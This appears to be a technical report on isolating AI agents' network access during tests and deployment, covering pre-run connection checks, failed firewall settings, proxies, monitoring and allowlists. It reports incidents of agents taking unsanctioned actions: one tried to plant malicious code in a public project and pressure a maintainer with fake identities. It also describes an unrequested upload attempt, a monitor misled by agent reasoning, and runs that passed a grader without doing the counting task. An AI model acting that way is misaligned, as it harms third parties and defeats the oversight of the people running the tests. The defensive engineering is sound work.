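In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem in tests where it had left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

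A test of the network settings would have found nothing wrong, since the settings matched AISI's intentions. The prompt also defined the task more fully than Anthropic's. According to OpenAI (2026), the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but it didn't explain how the agents could use the internet. AISI had judged open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and says it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Someone therefore has to check both that the block works and that the permitted connections are still a good idea.

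AISI discovered its problem much faster than Anthropic did. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and on 28 July the institute's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI ended every run within about an hour of the alert. It says monitoring designed for the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

### A check before every run

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards to use a setup much like a container with one permitted endpoint. By default, the test environment should connect only to the model's own API, the keys should stay outside the environment, and the tester should verify this configuration before every evaluation.

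For the container described earlier, which reaches the proxy through a relay on port 8080, the check could look like this:

```
before each run, in the agent's container, as the agent's user:

  these must fail
    connect to a test server by its IPv4 address
    connect to the test server by its IPv6 address
    connect to a service on the host machine
    look up the test server's name
    the same four again, from a child process
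      with the proxy variables removed
    ask the proxy for /v1/files

  this must succeed
    send a one-word prompt to /v1/messages

  if every result is as expected
    start the agent
  if any result is wrong or missing
    delete the container and alert the operator
```

The test server is a machine on the internet that the operator controls. A program outside the container should connect to it at about the same time as the attempt from inside, because otherwise a server that is switched off would look like a successful block. The service on the host needs the same check. The operator can also check the test server's log, which should contain no connection from the container.

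The check tests addresses and names separately because either can work without the other, and each can carry data out.

The child-process tests cover programs the agent starts, such as Git or Python. They run without the proxy variables because a successful connection would then show that those variables were the only barrier.

The request for `/v1/files`, Anthropic's file storage, tests whether the proxy enforces the narrow rule or allows the whole domain. An error message alone doesn't show that the proxy blocked the request, because Anthropic's servers might have rejected it instead. The operator should confirm in the proxy's log that the proxy refused the request and opened no outside connection.

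The permitted call has to succeed because a container with a broken relay would pass all the other tests, even though the agent could not reach the API. A successful call also shows that the proxy was running when it refused the forbidden request.

The program that decides whether to start the agent should run outside the container and treat a missing test result as a failure. After a failure, it should block the run rather than only issue a warning, because runs may start overnight when nobody is watching. Davidovich and colleagues' system also refuses to start an agent after a failed test.

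The check takes little longer than one short model call, so there is no strong reason to skip it. It has to run in the container the agent will use, since a separate test container could have different settings. The operator should also repeat it after any change to the container, the firewall, the proxy or the host's software, even if no run is due. Such a change is a good time for a slower test, in which the operator stops the proxy and confirms that the container has no other route out.

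#### Openings outside the agent's container

This check would have caught the open connection in the Opus 4.7 incident, where the container itself had internet access. It might have missed the other three incidents, because the models in them reached the internet through other machines or with login details they found. If the agent can reach a practice target, a database or any other machine, the operator has to run the same tests from there too. A container that can reach only the model has no such machines to test, so the check is much shorter.

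A fixed list also covers only the paths that somebody thought of. Anthropic therefore asks testers to have the model look for weaknesses before the real runs. The model reads the sandbox's configuration, then tries to get out, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise this closely. The sandbox should have no internet access and ideally sit inside a second sandbox. The model may find mistakes that the fixed list doesn't cover, but finding none doesn't prove that the sandbox is secure.

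The operator should also test that the agent can give up. In the January incident, the agent, an internal research model, accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but its command failed because of a mistake in the harness. It tried to give up seven more times during the run. When Anthropic replayed the run with a clear way to stop and a promise of no penalty, the model gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down.

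### Blocks that fail silently

Linux can accept a setting that should block network access and then fail to enforce it. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out* (November 2026) tested several ways to isolate a coding agent on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. One used systemd, the program that manages background services on most Linux computers, which has settings that should cut a service off from the network. In the test, user units, which are services defined by an ordinary user, appeared to have no network access but let all traffic through.

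An operator who read the configuration file would have seen a correct instruction to block the network. Ctrl.blog explains that systemd's firewall settings can fail because they depend on kernel features that may be missing, especially in a container or on a customised kernel. The user units may have failed for a different reason, but a connection test would reveal either problem.

Linux Audit describes a quick test for systemd's private network setting: start a program under the setting and have it list the network interfaces it can see. The list should contain only the loopback device, whereas without the setting it also includes the computer's real network card. The example runs with administrator rights, so an operator who copies it but runs the agent as an ordinary user has tested a different setup.

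InsiderLLM also tried a firewall rule that accepted traffic from every user except the agent. This rule had the opposite fault, because it refused the last packets of every other user's connections. A test of the agent alone would have passed, even though other users' programs ran into errors with no obvious cause. On a shared machine, the operator should therefore test an ordinary account as well.

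### Who controls the settings

Nothing inside the container, including the agent, the harness and any installed packages, should be able to change the network rules, the proxy's policy or the outcome of the check. Claude Cowork's virtual machine shows why it matters where a control runs. According to Anthropic, two of its six main isolation mechanisms operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work if the agent gained full administrator rights inside. The virtual machine enforces the other four itself, so the design can't rely on them in that situation.

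The tests have to run inside the container, so a malicious program there could fake their results. The logs of the test server and the proxy are kept outside the container and help the operator detect this. The operator can also check Docker's records on the host to see which networks the container belongs to.

When two organisations share the work, they need to agree on who is responsible for the setting. Irregular plans a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with its customers. It also wants to recheck each environment before every run, partly because somebody can register a real website under a fictional company's name after the test is written. A customer can also run the connection test itself instead of relying on its partner's description.

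### What to log and when to raise the alarm

The permanent record of each run should include the result of the check and the version of the network settings. Anthropic's first search missed the January incident because the reviewers failed to identify every set of transcripts from runs with internet access. If they had had a record of which runs had passed a connection test, they could have started with the ones that hadn't.

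Alerts are simpler for a container with one permitted endpoint than for a hacking test with open internet access, because any other outside connection is wrong whatever the task is. The following rules are a reasonable starting point:

| Event | Likely meaning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A connection to anything except the proxy succeeds | The block has failed | Stop every run that uses the same settings |
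| The network settings change during a run | A mistake or tampering | Stop the run and repeat the check |
| The proxy refuses a request | Often an ordinary attempt to download something | Log it, and alert someone if the agent keeps trying different routes |
| The agent sends much more data than usual | A leak or a program stuck in a loop | Pause the run and look at the requests |
| The agent is working but the proxy's log is empty | The logging has failed, or the agent has another route | Stop the run |

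Records of individual blocked attempts are worth keeping even when the attempts do no harm. InsiderLLM describes a case that the AI company Cohere published in October 2026. Alibaba's model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next was supposed to write a rule for detecting suspicious downloads. Without being asked, it tried to upload a short piece of test text to a cloud storage address. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox had no route out. This happened in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, and Cohere could not tell whether it was deliberate or left over from training. An operator who keeps only a sample of the logs can easily lose the record of such a rare event.

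Network alerts should not depend on the agent's explanation of what it is doing. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, a model that reads transcripts after a run, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions when it was shown the agent's reasoning, which led it to treat everything as simulated, and about 50% when it wasn't. Hiding the reasoning doesn't always help. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model only because that model wrote down that it had caused harm. An operator using such a monitor could run it with and without the reasoning, and send an alert if either version flags the run.

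An alert is of limited use once the data has left. Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Like any classifier, it works best as a backup to the connection test.

### What security software can't see

Stronger isolation can make an agent harder to monitor. Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on their staff's computers to watch for suspicious behaviour, such as a text editor reading password files. "Endpoint" here means the computer, not an API endpoint. Software on the host can usually see the individual processes in a plain container, but it sees a virtual machine as one large process.

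Companies considering Claude Cowork asked Anthropic why their endpoint detection and response (EDR) software could not monitor activity inside it. The isolation that contains Claude also keeps the security software out. As a partial remedy, Anthropic lets administrators export Cowork event logs in a standard format, but it acknowledges that retrieving logs after the fact is not the same as live monitoring. Companies that have to show regulators or customers that they monitor every computer could decide not to use the product because of this gap.

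With one permitted endpoint, the company can still watch network traffic live, because every request passes through a proxy outside the virtual machine. But it can no longer watch files and processes live, and the agent could delete half of a project without causing any unusual traffic.

The company could install monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but an agent with administrator rights there could switch it off. The software would also need a way to send its reports out, which would be a second opening to secure and test. A simpler option is to monitor the shared folder from the host, where existing security software can detect each change to the user's files, but not which program inside the virtual machine made it.

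## What work becomes harder without open network access

An agent whose only connection is to its model can't install new packages, read documentation online, search the web or exchange code with a remote repository. For a coding agent, this matters mainly when the container lacks something it needs. It can rename functions, write tests or fix a bug with the libraries already installed without further network access. A research agent can likewise analyse a dataset stored in the container, but it can't find recent papers or check current prices.

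Many tasks don't need the internet. For *cua-speedrun* (2026), a speed test for agents that operate a computer, three people reviewed the 369 tasks in OSWorld, an existing benchmark. They agreed that 295 (80%) don't require the agent to use a live public service. Some of these may still download fixed files during setup, so they suit a container prepared beforehand.

*DoGBench* (Liu, Silva et al., 2026) tested how well agents update the user documentation of open-source projects. The agents' containers could reach only the model provider. The researchers reviewed 683 runs on tasks where no agent had produced an acceptable change. In 73 runs, the agent tried to use the network, usually to install dependencies or check its formatting. Only 10 runs (1.5%) involved a search for outside evidence that a correct answer required. Agents may not have attempted requests they expected to fail, so the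 number of runs that needed such evidence could be higher. But in an earlier trial with web access, agents retrieved the project developers' own documentation in 26 of 85 runs, which would have made the scores meaningless.

### The "Permission Denied" study

In August 2026, Davidovich and colleagues published a study that measured more broadly how restrictions affect agents' performance. They tested 12 models, each in a harness such as Claude Code or Codex, on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. These are command-line jobs such as compiling a program, setting up a server or recovering lost files. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of three policies. The table gives the results for the 82 tasks that the researchers showed could still be completed under the strictest policy.

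| | Open | Ordinary user | Strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Administrator rights | Yes | No | No, with further limits on privileges |
| Files the agent can change | All | Those an ordinary user can change | A few working folders |
| Network | Open | Open | 205 domains |
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Finished with a wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
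| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

A proxy blocked every domain except the 205 on the list. The researchers based the list on the default allowlist for the cloud version of Claude Code and deliberately added no domains for particular tasks. The official solutions to 36 of the tasks used a total of 30 external domains, only nine of which were on the list.

Before each run, probes checked that the sandbox blocked forbidden operations and attempts to get around the restrictions, and that permitted operations still worked. If a check failed, the researchers started again in a new sandbox, so a faulty setup never counted as an agent's failure.

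Across all 89 tasks, the strict policy lowered success rates by 7.1 percentage points for Grok 4.5, the smallest drop, and by 18.3 for Claude Sonnet 5, the largest. It also raised the cost of running all 12 agents, by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5 had the largest cost increase.

Most of this loss probably didn't come from the network restriction. Success on the 82 tasks in the table fell by 7.4 points, and removing the agents' administrator rights caused 5.6 points of that drop while the network was still open. The remaining 1.8 points reflect the limits on network, files and privileges together, so the study can't isolate the effect of the network. Of the seven tasks that the strict policy made impossible, six required changes to protected folders and one required a blocked website.

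The agents rarely gave up when something failed. Of the 2,051 strict runs with complete records, 500 had at least one refused connection, and those runs averaged 10.5 refusals each. About 62% of the refusals came from repeat attempts at a destination that had already refused, although some were automatic retries by package installers. In 200 closely read runs of two tasks, almost all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a missing tool from source.

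#### What the study leaves open

These figures don't measure rule-breaking, because the agents never received the policy as an instruction and saw only ordinary error messages. A refused connection usually came from an agent trying to do its job. Building a tool from source is also a legitimate solution.

The closest thing to cheating occurred in a task that required counting the tokens in a Hugging Face dataset, which was impossible because the website was blocked. Thirteen runs still passed by submitting the right number. In the run that the researchers describe in detail, the agent never obtained the dataset. The model may have remembered the number from its training, though this can't be proven from the records. The grader checked only the number, so a run could pass without counting the tokens.

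The researchers also didn't test a single endpoint. Many of the solutions that worked under the strict policy downloaded packages from permitted sites, and those downloads would fail if the agent could reach only its model. Restricting an unprepared container to a single endpoint would therefore probably hurt performance much more than the 205-domain list did. But the official solutions to 53 of the 89 tasks use no outside domain, and some of the others download things they don't need, such as a COBOL compiler that is already in the container.

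An operator can find out in advance which tasks will become harder by replaying each task's official solution under the strict policy. The researchers did this before looking at how the agents did. On the 50 tasks where the solution still worked, the agents' success rate fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 where the researchers had to write a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%.

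### Images with the dependencies built in

The simplest substitute for downloading packages is to put them in the image, the saved set of files from which a container starts. An operator can prepare one in four steps:

1. Install the exact package versions that the project lists, on a machine with internet access, and copy in their documentation.
2. Remove any keys and private files that the task doesn't need.
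3. Run a task with a known solution while the network is closed, and add whatever turns out to be missing.
4. Record the image's digest, a fingerprint of its contents, and start every run from that exact image.

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) describes a thorough version of the third step for projects written in Go. A program runs the build offline using a local store of files. Whenever the build requests a missing file, the host fetches it and adds it to the store, until no requested files are missing. A task counts as usable only if the correct fix passes three times under the restriction and an empty fix fails three times. Testing the empty fix reveals tests that would pass regardless of what the agent did.

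Without open network access, an agent can't download packages during a run, so they have to be installed in the container image beforehand. If someone installs a malicious package while preparing the image, every later run will include it. The image also goes out of date, so agents may keep using a library version with a known security flaw until someone rebuilds it. Any library that nobody expected the agent to need will be missing.

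### A connected stage before a disconnected one

Another approach is to give each environment internet access while it installs software, then turn off access before the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex's cloud version runs setup scripts with full internet access, then starts the agent without it unless the user has turned it on.

Claude Code's cloud version applies the same network setting to the setup script and the agent's session. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* warns that package installation fails if the user sets network access to "None", even in the setup script. Changing the allowed hosts makes the script run again, so a user probably can't install packages under a wider setting and then switch to "None".

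Sandlock, Wang and Zheng's lightweight sandbox, can divide a job more finely because it confines individual commands. The kernel enforces rules known in advance, such as which folders a command may read. A supervisor outside the sandbox handles decisions that depend on what the command does, such as which address it tries to contact. The command can't start until the supervisor is ready, and Sandlock refuses any operation it can't check safely.

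With Sandlock, the harness can withdraw network access for the rest of the run once installation ends and testing begins. The supervisor detects this point by checking which program is starting. A malicious program could use a misleading name, so Wang and Zheng use the name only as a signal to tighten the rules. A program that never triggered the signal would keep its access, so it is safer to close the network before any untrusted code runs.

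Sandlock can also split a job into a pipeline of separate sandboxes that pass data to each other. In Wang and Zheng's example, one sandbox reads a private spreadsheet and passes the text to another, which converts it to capitals but can't open the original folder. An agent could use the same structure to read a stranger's document in a sandbox without network access and keep the document out of the sandbox that has it.

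Sandlock limits what each stage can do, but a compromised stage can still pass harmful data to the next one. The developer also has to decide how to divide the work into stages, because Sandlock enforces a bad split as strictly as a good one.

A malicious package installed during the connected stage can also leave harmful files in an environment's saved setup. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* explains that, for business customers of Codex's cloud version, everyone with access to an environment shares this setup, so one bad package could affect a whole team's sessions.

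### Cached web search

An agent that needs to look things up can search saved copies of web pages. Codex does this by default, searching an index that OpenAI maintains instead of opening live pages. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an administrator's setting that limits the company's own staff to cached search, and engineers can't override it.

A cached search doesn't contact the site, so an attacker who owns the site can't collect data hidden in the URL. OpenAI still receives the query, but it already receives the agent's conversation.

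Cached search can still expose an agent to planted text, because an attacker's page may be in the index. OpenAI therefore tells users to treat cached results as untrusted. Cached search is also unsuitable for many tests, because a saved copy of the published answer helps the agent as much as the live page would.

The index doesn't cover everything either. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* notes that ChatGPT can't retrieve a page that isn't in the index, and that coverage and freshness vary between sites and languages. An agent might find good documentation for a popular library but nothing about last week's release.

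Developers should also check which kind of search they have turned on. According to OpenAI's *Web search*, agents given search through OpenAI's API use live search by default.

### Tools outside the container

For jobs that need a live service, such as a company's code repository, the operator can provide a narrow tool that runs outside the container and contacts the service for the agent.

Claude Code's cloud version connects to GitHub through a separate proxy, even when network access is set to "None". The proxy holds the user's real GitHub key. The agent can download code and work with proposed changes, but it can upload only to the branch it is working on. Requests to GitHub's API reach only the repositories the user has attached to the session.

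Even these narrow functions create security risks. If the repository is public, uploading a branch publishes whatever the agent put in it, and a comment on a proposed change can give the agent an attacker's instructions.

Operators can also leave a tool on by accident, because a tool's traffic doesn't pass through the container's firewall. In the experiments for *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, the researchers restricted the network and turned off Codex's built-in web search, but a second search tool remained available through Codex's app server. Agents tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 runs, and the researchers excluded all five blocks of results that contained those runs. They had to turn off Codex's apps completely to disable the second tool.

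### Fixing a bug that needs a new library

Suppose a company's Python program imports spreadsheets from customers. It reads the current Excel format but crashes on older `.xls` files, because its library, openpyxl, doesn't support them. The xlrd library does, but it isn't installed in the container.

With only the model endpoint, the repair could go like this:

1. The agent reproduces the crash with a sample file and traces it to openpyxl.
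2. It tries to install xlrd and gets a network error.
3. It stops and reports which package it needs and why, as its instructions require.
4. A developer checks the package's name, source and version, then adds it to the image.
5. The agent continues in a new container with its earlier changes, finishes the repair and runs the tests.

The third step needs an explicit instruction because the agents in Davidovich and colleagues' study tended to build workarounds. Without one, an agent might spend hours writing its own `.xls` reader, which the company would then have to maintain. The whole delay might be ten minutes during the working day, or all night if the agent gets stuck at midnight.

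If the container can reach a package service as a second endpoint, the agent can install the Python package xlrd in seconds without human help. But Python's installer, pip, normally uses two domains, one to look up a package and one to download it, and anyone can publish packages there. A company mirror can provide both functions at one address, where the proxy can limit the agent to downloads.

A mirror that holds only approved packages and has no internet access avoids the kind of indirect connection that agents used in OpenAI's July incident. An agent that needs xlrd can get it only if someone has already approved it, and otherwise has to stop and ask. The mirror is most useful when agents might need any of several thousand approved packages, too many to include in every image.

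### When to add a second endpoint

A second endpoint saves time by preventing interruptions when an agent needs something from outside the container. Suppose a company runs an agent 1,000 times a month and each interruption takes 20 minutes. If 1.5% of runs need something from outside, as in Liu and colleagues' review, the endpoint saves about five hours a month. If 20% of runs need a new package, it saves about 67 hours. The company can compare this with the time spent maintaining the endpoint and checking what it can reach.

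Hours saved can't make up for an unacceptable leak, so the security questions come first. This gives the following rule:

```
add a second endpoint only if

  agents need something that nobody can supply in advance
  and it can't give strangers the agent's private data
  and it can't connect the agent to anything else
  and it saves more time than it takes to run and check
```

A disconnected, read-only mirror can meet these conditions, but a whole public code host can't if the agent has private data. If a service meets only the first and last conditions, a narrow outside tool may still provide the one function the agent needs. Whether a service meets the conditions can change when the agent starts handling different data, so the operator should check again then.

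### Broad allowlists or none

Anthropic's Claude Code cloud sessions use a broad allowlist by default. This setting, called "Trusted", includes package services, GitHub and the major cloud platforms, so ordinary projects can install their dependencies without configuration. OpenAI offers a similar list of about 70 domains as an option for Codex, and acknowledges that finding the right domains can take "some trial and error". A strict default might also backfire if users responded to the first failed installation by allowing everything.

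Davidovich and colleagues' results support the practicality of a broad list, since the network rules alone made only one of the 89 tasks impossible. But they also show how little such a list may block. In one task, the official solution downloaded a model from Hugging Face, which the list excluded. The researchers found identical files in Amazon's cloud storage, which was reachable because the list allowed every address under `amazonaws.com`. Anyone can rent storage there, including someone who wants to collect stolen data.

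Willison starts from no network access and lets the user add individual hosts. Because a sandbox doesn't depend on the model's judgement, he argues that this matters most with small, cheap models, which make more mistakes and are easier to trick. Codex's cloud version and Anthropic's sandbox for running Claude Code on a user's own computer also keep the agent offline by default. Anthropic lists `api.anthropic.com` as the only domain a session needs if it uses Anthropic's own service and signs in with an API key.

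Whether to start with a broad allowlist or an empty one depends largely on what the agent can read. An agent that works on a public project and has no secrets can leak little through a broad list, though it could still install a malicious package or misuse someone else's website. If the agent can read private code or customer records, an empty list is safer, and the operator can learn from each interruption what to add.

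OpenAI's policy for its own engineers starts with almost no network access. The example it published automatically allows only OpenAI's own domains and a Microsoft sign-in page. OpenAI uses logs to see how often the network rules block or interrupt work, and adjusts the setup where needed.
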